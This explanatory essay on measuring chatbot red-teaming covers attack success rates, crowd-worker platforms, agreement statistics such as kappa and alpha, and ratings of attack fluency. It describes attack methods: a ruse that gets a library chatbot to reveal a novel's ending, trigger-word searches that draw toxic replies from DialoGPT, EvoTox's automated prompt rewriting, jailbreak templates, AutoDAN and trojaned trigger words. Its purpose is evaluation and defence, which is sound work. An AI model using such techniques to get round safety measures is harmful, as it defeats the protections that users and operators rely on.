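# Crowd workers and automated attacks in testing conversational AI: reliability, cost and scale

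## How adversarial conversations are written, labelled and scored

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before others do. An attack on a chatbot is a conversation in which one side tries to make the chatbot produce something harmful or forbidden, such as an insult, a private address or instructions for a weapon. Researchers call this an adversarial conversation. Developers collect between a hundred and tens of thousands of these conversations at a time and identify which attacks succeeded. They use the results to train safer versions and to measure how safe the present version is.

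Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform, have done much of this work. Software can now do a good deal of it too, with one algorithm or language model writing the attacks and another grading the replies. The result is usually a percentage, the attack success rate, which doesn't by itself show who attacked, who judged, or what they counted.

### From a conversation to a success rate

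In a hypothetical example, a public library runs a chatbot that recommends crime novels, and the librarians have given it one rule, which is never to reveal the murderer. A tester tries to make it break the rule. She asks for a recommendation, lets the chatbot describe a novel, and then says she has finished the book and only wants to check that she understood the last chapter. The chatbot tells her that the murderer is the doctor. She has not opened the book, so from her side the attack worked.

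She holds ten conversations of this kind, two about each of five novels. Three annotators, people who assign labels to conversations, then read the transcripts and mark each one "revealed" or "kept". They work alone because labels from annotators who confer can't be used to measure whether new annotators would reach the same results, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. The librarians use the majority label, so if at least two of the three annotators mark "revealed" on four of the ten transcripts, they report an attack success rate of 40%.

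The same results could be reported just as accurately with other figures. If every conversation held four chatbot replies, and only one reply in each of the four successes revealed the murderer, the rate per reply is 4 in 40, or 10%. If the four successes involved three of the five novels, the rate per novel is 60%. Requiring a unanimous verdict might lower the rate per conversation to 30%. An attack success rate therefore means little without its unit and its rule for success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare rates without this information, so many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger are unsupported.

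### Two jobs, and who does them

The tester and the annotators did different work, and either job can go to a machine without the other.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people write the attacks and assessed the results in three ways. The 324 crowd workers wrote 38,961 attacks, typing a short description of the plan before each one. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies from the model and picked the more harmful. When the conversation ended, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the transcripts on the same scale, and for some calculations the team turned these ratings into a yes or no by counting 3 and above as success. The team also used the workers' choices between paired replies to train a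 model that gave each chatbot reply a harmlessness score. A lower score meant a more harmful reply, so attacks that workers rated as more successful tended to have lower scores. The match was imperfect, and the team reported both measures.

In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022), Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues used software instead of people to write the attacks, partly because they held that human attackers cost too much and do not scale. The dialogue model DialoGPT generated 100 conversations, with the attack on the third turn. The attack builds on an older algorithm, which starts with a string of filler words such as "the the the" and repeatedly swaps words for others that make a toxic reply more probable. The result is gibberish that a filter can easily spot. The team's method instead keeps one trigger word at a time and gives it to the dialogue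 model, along with the conversation so far, to write a whole message. In the strongest version, toxicity classifiers (programs that score how abusive a text is) then select the most toxic of the candidate messages. Three classifiers scored the replies, and three crowd workers per conversation marked whether the reply after the attack was toxic.

Scores can be unreliable when the same person or program both writes the attacks and judges the results. Software that uses one classifier to select its attacks and to score them may have learned only that classifier's quirks. Mehrabi and colleagues checked for this by using one classifier to select attacks and two others to score the replies, and the attack did about as well. A human writer who grades the outcome may also be biased, since the writer knows what the attack was meant to do and may want it to have worked. When Ganguli and colleagues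 excluded the writer's rating and compared only the three reviewers, agreement rose modestly. This is consistent with writer bias, but it does not show whether the writer or the reviewers were right.

### How a crowdsourcing platform works

Crowd workers in both studies came mostly or wholly from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) describes it as a marketplace where people earned a few cents at a time for work that computers could not do. Amazon closed it permanently on September 30, 2026, according to the company's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), but its rules still matter for anyone reading the studies that relied on it.

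A researcher, whom the platform called a "requester", posted a task with instructions and a fixed price. Any active worker could take it unless the requester set qualifications. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists the common ones: the number of past tasks that requesters had approved, the percentage approved, the worker's country or US state, and a "Masters" badge for sustained good work. Another qualification, the one red-teaming studies most obviously need, selected adults who had agreed to see potentially offensive material. Requesters could also define their own, for instance from a worker's accuracy on their earlier tasks. The approval percentage was a weaker filter than it looks, because Amazon set it at 100% for workers with fewer than 100 submissions. A requester who asked only for 95% therefore let in every newcomer.

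Workers were paid only after approval. Requesters had a set period to review a submission, after which the platform approved it automatically. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject only work that showed no effort, and not to penalise workers who had misread unclear instructions. A rejection cost the worker the payment and lowered their approval percentage, which most workers guarded closely because other requesters used it to decide whom to admit.

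Prolific, a competing platform that remains open, works similarly. The researcher sets a reward, which Prolific pays in full however long the worker takes. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* sets a minimum of $8 an hour, based on the estimated completion time, and recommends at least $12. Researchers can refuse payment only on narrow grounds. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* lists failed attention checks (questions planted to catch people who are not reading), skipped crucial questions, obvious lack of effort, and completion times more than three standard deviations below the average. If a worker scores below an accuracy threshold the researcher has chosen, the researcher may exclude those answers from the analysis but must still pay for them. Workers with too many rejections lose access to the platform. Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* also caps the number of rejections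 in each study and sets automatic approval after 21 days.

These rules affect the two jobs differently. An annotator who marks every transcript "safe" may be clicking without reading, or may believe that every transcript is safe. Unless an attention check shows which is true, the researcher will probably pay for the labels and decide separately whether to trust them. For writing, the main weakness is that a fixed price rewards speed. Ganguli and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers per set of five conversations and found that some reused a template. These workers asked for an insulting term for a particular group, beginning with a particular letter, and then changed the group and the letter. Each attempt counted as an attack, but the developers learned nothing new from most of them.

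### Agreement beyond chance

Annotators do not always label a transcript the same way. The simplest way to measure how often they agree is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. But guessing also produces agreement. Two people who pick labels at random will match half the time when there are two labels and a third of the time when there are three. Raw agreement on a yes-or-no task is therefore not comparable with raw agreement on a five-point scale.

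Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that guessing would produce. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa share one formula:

kappa = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

P is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance.

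Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and its Pe depends on how often each of them uses each label. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One uses "statement" for 30% of the utterances and the other for 40%. By chance they would both choose "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the utterances, and both choose "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Pe is the sum of these, 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

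Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators. Here are the library's ten conversations:

| Conversations | "Revealed" votes | "Kept" votes | Agreement on each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 6 to 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

P is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label, averaged over all the conversations. Three annotators make three pairs. On a unanimous conversation all three pairs match, so its agreement is 1. On a two-to-one split only one pair matches, so its agreement is 1/3. For any number of annotators n, a conversation's agreement is the sum of v(v − 1) over all the labels, divided by n(n − 1), where v is the number of votes for each label. With eight unanimous conversations and two split ones, P = (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.867.

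Pe is calculated from the pooled votes. Of the 30 votes, 12 are "revealed" and 18 are "kept", so their shares are 0.4 and 0.6. Two votes drawn at random from a pool with these shares would both be "revealed" with probability 0.4² = 0.16, and both "kept" with probability 0.6² = 0.36. Pe is the sum, 0.52, so kappa = (0.867 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.72.

Fleiss' kappa shares its name with Cohen's but extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi. It estimates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled votes, whereas Cohen's uses each annotator's label frequencies separately. The two seldom differ much in practice. On the 100 utterances above, pooling gives 0.34 instead of 0.35.

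Both kappas, in their basic form, treat every disagreement as equally bad. That is awkward on a scale from 0 to 4, where a 3 against a 4 is a quibble and a 0 against a 4 is a flat contradiction. Krippendorff's alpha deals with this by working from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance, and the researcher decides how far apart any two labels are. One common choice is the squared difference, under which 3 against 4 counts as 1 and 0 against 4 counts as 16. Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, which is useful when crowd workers join and leave during a study. For yes-or-no labels, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, and on the library's votes it is 0.73. The choice between the two measures matters more for graded ratings. Ganguli and colleagues computed Fleiss' kappa on their five-point ratings,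 with the writer and the three reviewers as raters, and got 0.32. When they reduced the ratings to success or failure, it rose to 0.49. Part of that gap is probably due to small differences between ratings, which Fleiss' kappa had counted as full disagreements.

### When unsafe replies are rare

Most replies from a well-trained chatbot are harmless, and this has a large effect on kappa. If two annotators label 100 conversations, agree on 90 of them and use the label "unsafe" equally often, kappa still depends on how often they use that label.

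| Conversations each annotator marks unsafe | Both say unsafe | Only one says unsafe | Both say safe | Pe | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

Raw agreement is 90% in every row. When nearly all transcripts are labelled "safe", two people who hardly read them will still agree most of the time, so 90% is little better than chance. In the bottom row, it is slightly worse than chance.

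Published results also show high raw agreement with low chance-corrected agreement when one label dominates. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes four text-labelling studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raw agreement exceeded 85% in all four, but alpha stayed below 0.45. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels, the great majority of them "correct", but Cohen's kappa was 0.067.

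Researchers disagree about how to interpret these low kappa values. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats them as deflated and reports raw agreement beside them, so that readers can tell real inconsistency from an effect of lopsided labels. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* also reports an adjusted kappa that removes the effect of the imbalance. Artstein and Poesio think the low values are justified. They define reliability as the ability to tell the categories apart, so when one category is rare, the only real test is whether annotators agree on which items belong in it. They show algebraically that kappa is then close to the proportion of one annotator's rare-category items that the other annotator also put in that category. In the middle row of the table, that proportion is 5 in 10, close to the kappa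 of 0.44.

For red-teaming, their reading seems better, because the rare label is the successful attack and the attack success rate counts only successful attacks. In the bottom row, both annotators would report a success rate of 5% without agreeing on a single successful attack. Raw agreement is still worth reporting alongside kappa, if only because kappa is unstable when it depends on a handful of unsafe items. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, changing one label can shift alpha dramatically when there are 100 texts and few positives.

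### Words for kappa values

Many papers describe kappa values with adjectives, usually from the scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977): below 0 is poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch wanted consistent terms for discussing one example, two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis from the same records. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", but papers still use them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which compares human raters with an automated judge, reports 86.7% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.71, and calls this agreement "substantial", citing Landis and Koch.

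Content analysts, who code texts for social research, are stricter. They consider values above 0.8 good and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8, a custom Artstein and Poesio trace to Klaus Krippendorff. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". A kappa of 0.71 therefore counts as substantial in one tradition but supports only tentative conclusions in the other. Red-teaming papers also describe overlapping ranges differently. Mehrabi and colleagues, with values from 0.44 to 0.59, wrote of "reasonable" agreement, while Ganguli and colleagues, with values from 0.32 to 0.55, wrote of "poor to fair". In a small sample, a single vote can change the description. If the one annotator who voted "revealed" on the library's fifth conversation had voted "kept", kappa would have risen from 0.72 to 0.86, and agreement would have been rated almost perfect instead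 of substantial.

### Agreement and correctness

Suppose the chatbot, pressed for the murderer, makes up an ending and blames the gardener. None of the three annotators has read the novel, so they all mark the secret as "revealed". They agree perfectly, but they are wrong, because the chatbot hasn't given away the real ending. Their agreement shows that the labels are reliable, meaning that other people following the same instructions would probably produce the same ones. A label is valid only if it is true of the conversation. Poor agreement is a warning about validity, since annotators who contradict one another cannot all be right, but good agreement doesn't show that the labels are valid. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators who agree on a wrong label to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both mistaken.

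Some of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected asked for instructions to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and the team did not know whether its crowd workers had the knowledge to judge the replies. A whole panel of laypeople can mistake a fluent but useless recipe for a successful attack, or miss a dangerous detail, so adding more laypeople would not help.

Automated judges can also share a bias. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with clinicians on 50 answers to medical questions, and all four judges passed more answers as appropriate than the stricter clinician did. Measuring only the agreement among the judges would not have revealed this leniency. The two independent clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), so how lenient a judge appears depends partly on which clinician it is compared with.

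## Crowd ratings of coherence, relevance and fluency in attacked conversations

The library's annotators only had to decide whether the chatbot revealed the murderer, but annotators can also rate how natural the attack was. Fluency is whether a message reads as natural language, relevance is whether it fits what came before, and coherence is whether the whole conversation makes sense. Researchers ask about these qualities because a filter can block gibberish before it reaches the chatbot but may miss an attack that looks like ordinary conversation. An ordinary user might also type something similar to such an attack by accident.

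Mehrabi and colleagues had crowd workers rate coherence, relevance and fluency in their 2022 study. The chatbot they attacked, DialoGPT, is far weaker than today's, so the attacks' success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The ratings remain useful because researchers still use similar scales with the same weaknesses.

### Three attacks on DialoGPT

DialoGPT generated both sides of every conversation, which ran for ten turns. Half of the conversations opened with a sentence on a neutral topic and half with a more sensitive one from Reddit. The attacks worked about equally well in both cases.

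The simplest of the three attacks uses only the older word-swapping algorithm to produce a phrase of six tokens (words or pieces of words). The algorithm doesn't select for meaning, and one result was "acist neighborhoodsJohnson carry morals Ukrain". The second attack adds a language-model constraint, so that the search also favours phrases that are probable as language. This should make the phrase read better, but it still has nothing to do with the surrounding conversation. In the third, the team's own attack, DialoGPT writes ten candidate messages to fit the conversation and the classifiers pick the most toxic. Below, these are called the unconstrained phrase, the constrained phrase and the fitted message.

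The team first measured naturalness automatically, using perplexity, which is a score of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p1 to pn:

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n)

If the three words of a message have probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50, their product is 1/1,000 and the perplexity is 10. On average, the model predicted the words as well as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Perplexity tends to be low for ordinary text and is very high for gibberish.

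The table gives the average perplexities, computed with the language model GPT-2, and the workers' agreement on each question, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

| Attack | Perplexity | Kappa, coherence | Kappa, fluency | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, toxic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained phrase | about 10,000,000 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Constrained phrase | about 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
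| Fitted message | about 160 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| No attack | about 39 | not rated | not rated | not rated | not rated |

The constraint reduced perplexity by a factor of a thousand, and fitting the message to the conversation reduced it by a further factor of about sixty. The fitted messages still had four times the perplexity of DialoGPT's ordinary conversation.

Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 100 conversations per attack, giving 900 annotations in total. They scored the attack's fluency, its relevance to the earlier messages and the coherence of the whole conversation from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), then marked the reply to the attack as toxic or not toxic.

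The fitted message scored highest on coherence, relevance and fluency, with mostly moderate to good scores for fluency. The unconstrained phrase scored very poorly on all three. About 20% of the toxicity verdicts were "toxic" for each attack. The team's new attack therefore read much better than the older one and worked about as often.

Toxic replies were the minority, so workers agreed on them less reliably than the respectable-looking kappas for toxicity suggest. With 20% of verdicts toxic and a kappa of 0.53, a second worker would agree with another's "toxic" verdict a little over 60% of the time.

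### No ordinary conversations for comparison

The workers rated only attacked conversations, so their scores have no baseline like the 39 for perplexity, and there is no way to tell how much an attack lowered them. The missing baseline matters more than usual because DialoGPT was talking to itself. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) had seven chatbots converse with themselves, and one quickly degenerated, although it did better with people. If DialoGPT's conversations with itself also tend to degenerate, workers would have rated them lower for coherence even without an attack.

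The toxicity verdicts have the same gap. Some of the 20% may be replies that DialoGPT would have made anyway. Mehrabi and colleagues tested a variant that sends the least toxic of the ten candidate messages instead of the most toxic. This lowered the average toxicity of the replies from 0.21 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the workers did not rate this variant.

Scores for machine-written text can look different when workers also rate ordinary text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate natural sentences and machine-written ones of a kind meant to conceal an attacker's trigger words. On a scale from 1 to 5, the machine-written sentences averaged 3.84 for fluency, which looks mediocre alone but is slightly higher than the natural sentences' 3.77. For fit with the context, the machine-written sentences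 averaged 3.54 and the natural ones 2.98. Real writers often move on to a new point in the next sentence, and workers may have marked them down for it. A high relevance score may therefore mean that a message stays unusually close to the topic, rather than that it is typical of human conversation.

The unconstrained phrase is also a very weak comparison. Almost any grammatical sentence would score higher than a string of word fragments, so workers who barely read the transcripts could have produced the same ranking. This problem doesn't affect the kappas, because the team calculated them separately for each attack.

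A more basic problem is that a fluent message can still be an obvious attack. The team called its attacks "imperceptible", meaning that they were fluent, relevant and coherent. But "Who is the murderer?" is a fluent and relevant question to ask the library's chatbot, and any librarian would recognise it as an attempt to break the rule. The fitted messages have a similar weakness because the method picks the most toxic candidate. They averaged 0.61 on Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, which is above the team's own cut-off of 0.5 for calling a message toxic. A chatbot that ran Perspective on incoming messages would probably have flagged most of them.

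A direct test would mix attacked and ordinary conversations, ask readers to identify the attacks, and count both the attacks they missed and the ordinary messages they mistook for attacks.

### Ratings of a defence

Mehrabi and colleagues also had workers rate three defences, again with three workers per conversation. The 27 conversations for each defence produced 243 annotations in total, and the kappas ranged from 0.42 to 0.56.

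In the simplest defence, when a classifier finds that the chatbot's draft reply is toxic, the chatbot instead suggests a new topic, picked at random from 1,087 safe ones. Another defence hides the attacker's trigger words and has the chatbot reply again. It is useful only as a benchmark, since a real defender wouldn't know which words were the trigger. The team's own defence finds the words that made the draft toxic, then hides the words in the attacker's message that led to them and generates a new reply. If the new reply is still toxic, it hides more words and tries again.

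Changing the subject and the team's own defence both eliminated toxic replies, according to the classifier Toxic-bert. This is weak evidence for the team's defence, which uses Toxic-bert to decide when a reply is safe enough to send. The workers gave the team's defence the highest scores for fluency and relevance, but rated changing the subject poorly for relevance.

The low score follows almost directly from the question, because a reply that deliberately leaves the topic is irrelevant even when leaving is sensible. The workers were not asked whether the chatbot had handled the situation well, and some people might prefer a chatbot that declines to continue an abusive exchange. The ratings do show a drawback of this defence when the classifier raises a false alarm, because a user who meant no harm then sees the chatbot change the topic for no apparent reason.

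### Rewritten prompts

Later work has moved from trigger words to rewriting whole prompts. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) present EvoTox, a program that starts from a potentially harmful question in an existing dataset. One language model rewrites the question in five ways, the model under test answers each version, and Perspective scores the answers for toxicity. The version with the most toxic answer becomes the starting point for the next round, unless the previous starting point drew a more toxic answer. The search runs for ten rounds.

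The people who rated these prompts and answers were not crowd workers. For fluency, the team recruited 81 people from its own personal and professional networks, about three quarters of whom had advanced English. These raters compared 60 pairs of prompts and said which prompt in each pair was more fluent and by how much. The team converted their judgments to a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference.

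Raters found EvoTox's prompts slightly less fluent than the original questions (−0.14). They found them more fluent than "jailbreak" templates (0.50), which are hand-written texts for getting round a model's safety training, and more fluent than prompts from AutoDAN (0.13), a program that automatically alters such templates. The original questions provide the ordinary baseline that the DialoGPT study lacked, but the raters saw each prompt on its own, so they could not judge its relevance or coherence within a conversation.

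Agreement among raters was low. With five answer options, the kappas for the three comparisons involving EvoTox were 0.07, 0.18 and 0.15, all "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale. When the team merged "slightly" and "much" more fluent, only the comparison with the jailbreak templates rose to "fair", at 0.28. For the comparison with the original questions, low agreement is partly favorable to EvoTox, because raters who see no difference between two prompts have little basis for agreeing on which is more fluent. For the comparison with AutoDAN, it is a reason to be cautious about a small average preference.

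Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists rated the toxicity of 60 answers from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic), with 15 raters for each half of the sample. Answers to the original questions averaged 1.6 and answers to the final rewrites averaged 4.5. Agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.42 and 0.43. The gap is too large for a few strict raters to explain, and it is good evidence that the search led to answers that people find toxic, as well as to high Perspective scores.

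The ratings also suggest that a fixed classifier cut-off could miss much of what people would call toxic. In preliminary runs, EvoTox's answers levelled off at an average Perspective score of about 0.35. A cut-off of 0.5, like the one in the DialoGPT study, would have classed a typical answer as harmless, but the psychologists' average rating was between "very" and "extremely" toxic. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Corbo and colleagues used the highest of six category scores.

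### Three scores or one impression

Workers rated the fitted message higher than the alternatives on fluency, relevance and coherence. It may have been better in all three ways, or workers may have formed a single impression of each conversation and based all three ratings on it.

In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to give replies to Twitter conversations an overall score from 1 to 5. They also tried asking how on-topic each reply was. The two scores had a correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect match), and workers often gave the same number for both.

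On the other questions, workers barely agreed about how specific a reply was (kappa 0.12) or how much background knowledge the conversation required (0.05). When the team asked how common a reply was instead of how specific, kappa rose to 0.31, which suggests that workers had found the original wording hard to understand. The team kept only the overall score. It did not ask about fluency because people had written three quarters of the replies. The study therefore provides more evidence about relevance than about coherence or fluency.

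The ratings of defences partly test whether workers can distinguish relevance from the other qualities. A stock sentence proposing a new topic is fluent but irrelevant, and Mehrabi and colleagues identified low relevance as its weakness. Workers can apparently make the distinction when the problem is this obvious, but it is less certain that they can do so for a typical attack message. The average scores for coherence, relevance and fluency shouldn't count as independent findings unless the researchers also report how closely the scores correlate.

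### Rating one conversation or comparing two

People also differ in how strictly they use rating scales, and the first conversations they see influence how they score the rest. Li and colleagues therefore argue that scores from different papers are generally not comparable.

A common alternative is to show two replies and ask which is better. This is quick, and strict and generous raters can make the same choice. But a rater who sees only one turn can't tell that a chatbot keeps repeating itself. Li and colleagues instead showed workers two whole conversations side by side and asked them to choose between the chatbots. In one set of ten comparisons among four chatbots and human speakers, this method found eight statistically significant differences, while rating scales found six.

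The wording of the question also affected how often workers agreed. Li and colleagues showed the same pair of conversations to about 20 workers for each wording. When they asked workers to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which was more interesting, 86.7% picked the same speaker. When they asked only which speaker was more boring, agreement fell to 69.6%. That is a large difference for such similar questions, though it comes from small samples and a single pair of conversations.

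Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared the main methods directly. Workers either rated a bot they had chatted with or chose between two bots, either after every turn or for the whole conversation. The team compared a strong chatbot with a copy that could give shorter replies, a much smaller model, and a model not trained on conversation datasets. The table shows how often the strong chatbot won when the question was which bot the worker would prefer to talk to.

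| The strong chatbot against | Choosing after each turn | Choosing between whole conversations | Rating each turn | Rating the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| A much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| A model without conversation training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best in every case. Side-by-side comparison made differences in length obvious, and workers may have preferred longer replies. Having workers choose after each turn was by far the best way to show the weakness of the model without conversation training, whose replies often made little sense in context. When workers were asked which speaker sounded more human, the strong chatbot won 93% of the time with that method, but only 54% when they compared whole conversations. Smith and colleagues suggest that a senseless reply is easier to notice during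 a conversation than when reading it afterwards.

If they are right, the ratings in the DialoGPT study may overstate how natural the attacks seemed, because its workers read finished transcripts. The timing of the attack might have had a similar effect. In the study by Smith and colleagues, workers' scores for later turns were more closely related to their final rating of the conversation than their scores for earlier turns were, possibly because they remembered the later turns better. An attack on the third turn of ten may therefore have had little effect on a score for the whole conversation. However, the workers in the Smith study had just held the conversations themselves, so the same pattern may not apply to workers who read transcripts.

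Smith and colleagues also found that single ratings depended heavily on the day of collection, so they had to test all four chatbots at the same time. For attacked conversations, the obvious design is to compare two versions of the same conversation, with and without the attack, which would remove the effects of both day and topic.

Researchers still use both single ratings and choices between pairs of responses, and they now also use them to check automated judges. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) tests its judge on both, including a set of 1,920 dialogues that people scored from 1 to 5. If the human scores are biased, a judge with the same bias can look accurate.

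### Crowd workers and English teachers

Better questions do not help much if the raters can't do the task. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested this by asking Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers to rate short stories from 1 to 5. People wrote 200 of the stories, and GPT-2 wrote the other 200, which were plainly worse. A new group of workers rated the human stories on each of three days.

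| Raters | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 stories | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers who saw both side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, who saw them a week apart | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

When workers saw only GPT-2's stories or only human-written ones, GPT-2's scores were close to the human writers', and on the day the human writers did worst, the relevance scores were almost the same. Workers who saw both kinds together gave GPT-2 much lower scores. The teachers also gave GPT-2 much lower scores, even though they rated the two sets separately. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers rated only one or two.

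Crowd workers give poor text good marks when they see no good text beside it, which is the strongest evidence that leaving out ordinary conversations matters. A "moderate" or "good" score for an attack message therefore shows little about how it compares with a normal one.

Other teachers have also preferred human writing. Karpinska and colleagues got similar results from three teachers they hired on the freelance platform Upwork. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) mixed the two kinds of story at random and gave them to three new teachers. They again preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, where the preference was unclear.

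In Clark, August and colleagues (2021), untrained raters guessed whether a person or a machine had written a text, and some cited the same feature as evidence for opposite answers. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that crowd workers' ratings sometimes bear almost no relation to those of linguists, and that crowd workers tend to judge the form of a text more than its content. This tendency is a particular concern for relevance and coherence, which depend on content. Fluency is mostly a matter of form, so it is probably the safest of the three to leave to crowd workers.

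Even the teachers found coherence hard to rate in the GPT-2 stories, because they kept trying to work out what the author could have meant. Relevance was easier, since many stories clearly did not follow their prompt. The teachers' agreement on these stories, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54 for relevance and 0.17 for coherence.

The workers who rated the DialoGPT conversations agreed with each other far more than those who rated these stories, for whom alpha never exceeded 0.27. The difference could be due to chat messages being shorter than stories, or to a three-point scale being simpler than a five-point one. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a stable average rating. The DialoGPT study had three ratings per item, while *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that tasks such as story generation needed five to ten.

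### Screening the workers

Researchers usually try to solve these problems by admitting only workers with good records. Mehrabi and colleagues required Amazon's Masters badge, more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 85%. The last condition excluded very few workers, because requesters rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more.

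Karpinska and colleagues tested such filters on the human-written stories. Requiring a high approval rate and 1,000 approved tasks made little difference. Restricting the task to workers in English-speaking countries helped more. But when they repeated the task on another day with the same filters, agreement on coherence fell from 0.14 to −0.03, which is worse than chance.

The main problem was that many workers were not reading. Amazon's records overstate working time because a worker can accept several tasks at once and do them one after another while the clock runs on all of them. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between submissions. One worker averaged 360 seconds per story in Amazon's records but actually averaged 22 seconds. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four questions. Raising the requirements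 to a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks reduced this only to 35%.

*Style Over Substance* (2023) combined strict entry requirements with checks on the work itself. Workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting an answer, and each could complete at most 20 annotations. The wait stops the fastest clicking, but it is only half the time that Karpinska and colleagues considered a low minimum for a short story. The cap prevents a few very productive workers from supplying much of the data.

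Lowe and colleagues removed every worker who failed an attention check or whose agreement with other workers had a kappa below 0.2. The remaining workers had a median kappa of 0.63. The filtering probably improved the data, but it also makes the 0.63 hard to interpret, because removing people who disagree raises agreement even if some of them were careful readers with a different opinion. This is a risk with toxicity because careful people disagree about it.

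Li and colleagues avoided this by giving each worker one comparison with a known answer, between a conversation among people and one with a weak chatbot, and discarding the work of anyone who preferred the chatbot. A study of attacked conversations could use the unconstrained phrases as a similar check. They are too easy to beat to be a very useful baseline, but a worker who rates one of them as fluent has almost certainly not read it.

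None of these checks would reliably catch a worker who pastes the transcript into a language model and submits its ratings. The model would recognise the gibberish and pass a language test, and the worker could wait out a time limit. Most of the ratings above date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when this was much harder to do. In newer ratings, high agreement is less clearly a sign that workers read the conversation, because three workers who consult the same chatbot will probably submit closely matching scores and produce a high kappa without reading it.

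## Campaigns in which crowd workers write the attacks

Writing an attack is harder to fake than scoring a transcript, which a worker can do plausibly while barely reading it. The system responds to an attack at once, so the worker can see whether the message worked. Facebook used this immediate feedback in 2019, when crowd workers tried to get offensive messages past a filter, and in 2020, when they tried to provoke chatbots. Anthropic ran a much larger campaign against its own models in 2022. The workers found many failures, but what they tried depended heavily on the system they were attacking, their pay and their instructions.

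### Fooling a filter

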